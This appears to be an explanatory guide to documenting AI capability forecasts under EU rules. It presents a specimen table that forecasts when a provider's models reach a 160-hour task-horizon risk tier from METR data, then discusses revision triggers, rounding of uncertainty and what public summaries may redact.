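| Crossing date | 10th percentile August 2027, median January 2028, 90th percentile September 2028; about 45% within 12 months |
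| Starting point | Latest internal model: 16 hours, 95% interval 8.5 to 55 |
| Method | Simulation with doubling times of 89, 131 and 196 days, weighted 30%, 50% and 20%; code and unrounded results on file |
| Main judgement call | The weights; with 60%, 30% and 10%, the percentiles move to 7, 11 and 17 months |
| Assumptions | Growth stays exponential; the provider keeps pace with the best models; errors in starting point and rate are independent |
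| Not in the range | Structural break: if the doubling time halves in June 2027, the central scenario moves from February 2028 to October 2027. Scatter of individual models around the trend. Errors in human times for long tasks |
| From capability to risk | No probability of harm. The provider presumes that a model at this tier needs the planned safeguards unless tests on real research projects show otherwise |
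| Data | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 results of January 2026; copy on file |
| Models excluded | 19 older models that METR did not re-estimate, except GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, whose old results help to set the 196-day rate |
| Rival forecasts | METR's trend of November 2026, doubling every 3.6 months: 12 months. Starting horizon of 34 hours, estimated from a capability index: 10 months. Starting horizon of 87 hours: 4 months; given no weight because it is outside the measured interval |
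| Interests | The risk team made the forecast and the chief risk officer approved it; both hold company shares. METR supplied the trend data and has tested the provider's models |
| Sign of crossing | 70% success on 40-hour tasks |
| Revise if | A model reaches 50% on 40-hour tasks before April 2027; METR corrects or replaces its data; a new training method at least doubles algorithmic efficiency |
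| Scoring | Brier score for the 12-month probability on 1 December 2027; comparison of the actual date with the percentiles once the provider crosses the tier |

The "sign of crossing" is necessary because current tests cannot confirm that a model has reached 160 hours. According to METR, the suite used to estimate these doubling times is unreliable above 16 hours. METR's newer tasks reach about a working week, a quarter of the tier. Because risk tiers must be measurable, the provider cannot postpone deciding how to measure this one.

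Using 40-hour tasks instead is imperfect because the estimated horizon depends on the steepness β in METR's formula. A model that succeeds on 70% of these tasks has a horizon of about 160 hours if β is 0.6, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, but only about 93 hours if β is 1. The provider accepts that it may declare the crossing too early, and it should replace the 40-hour tasks when longer ones become available.

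### When to revise the forecast

A provider should choose its triggers before it sees the next results. Otherwise it can dismiss each surprise as an outlier. In the central scenario, the provider's models reach 50% success on 40-hour tasks in late May 2027. The specimen's first trigger is reaching that level before April, which would require a doubling time of about 92 days or less, close to that of the fastest of the three scenarios.

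Some triggers affect only the Framework. If METR publishes a shorter doubling time, the provider's future models may cross the tier sooner, but its current model has not become more dangerous. The Model Report needs an update only if the provider relied on the old rate in that report, for example to set the safety margin.

Other triggers affect both documents. If new agent software raises the released model's horizon from 16 to 40 hours, the provider must reconsider its justification for accepting that model's risks. It should list such an event in the Model Report among the conditions that would undermine that justification, and update the report within a reasonable time after it occurs. If the provider makes the change itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the change.

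The provider has to have these conditions ready early. The AI Office may let a provider acting in good faith submit a Model Report up to 15 business days late, but the provider must send an interim report without delay, and that report must include the conditions.

A provider should keep the old forecast on file after a revision so that it can check whether its revisions improve accuracy. Cotra's original range for the end of 2026, for example, now looks more accurate than the forecast that replaced it.

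### Stating uncertainty without false precision

At 131 days per doubling, the trend reaches the tier in 435 days. The provider should report this as about 14 months, because a different choice of weights moves the median by more than two months. It should also round the simulated 44% probability of crossing within a year to "about 45%". It should keep the unrounded results in the working file so that others can reproduce them.

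A METR author sees little sense in caring whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. At a doubling time of 131 days, a 10% longer horizon represents only 18 days of progress.

Other fields have established formats for documenting uncertainty. The European Food Safety Authority asks its assessors to list the sources of uncertainty, give a probability for the combined effect of as many as they can, and describe the rest in words. In the specimen, the percentiles cover the uncertainty that can be quantified, and the "not in the range" field describes the rest.

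The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" as at least 90%, and it rates confidence in the evidence separately. In those terms, the invented provider will very likely cross its tier by September 2028, but it has low confidence in that forecast because the range leaves out a structural break. A provider should report both the probability and its confidence, because readers need a date to plan with and need to know how weak the evidence for it is.

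### What the public version may leave out

A provider must give the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it internally. It must also provide the full Model Report, from which it may remove only what national security laws require. EU confidentiality rules protect both documents, so trade secrets are no reason to withhold an assumption from the AI Office.

The public summary can be shorter. The provider may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. In the specimen, this could include the training schedule, unpublished index scores and the test tasks, since a company could train a model on those tasks. The provider can still publish the percentiles, the main judgement call, the uncertainties outside the range and the score of its previous forecast.

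If the provider has to remove exact dates, it can publish a wider range, such as "between mid-2027 and late 2028". It should not publish a more confident forecast than the one it gives the AI Office. With one more sentence, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 could have included the company's private view that its research might have sped up more than twofold.
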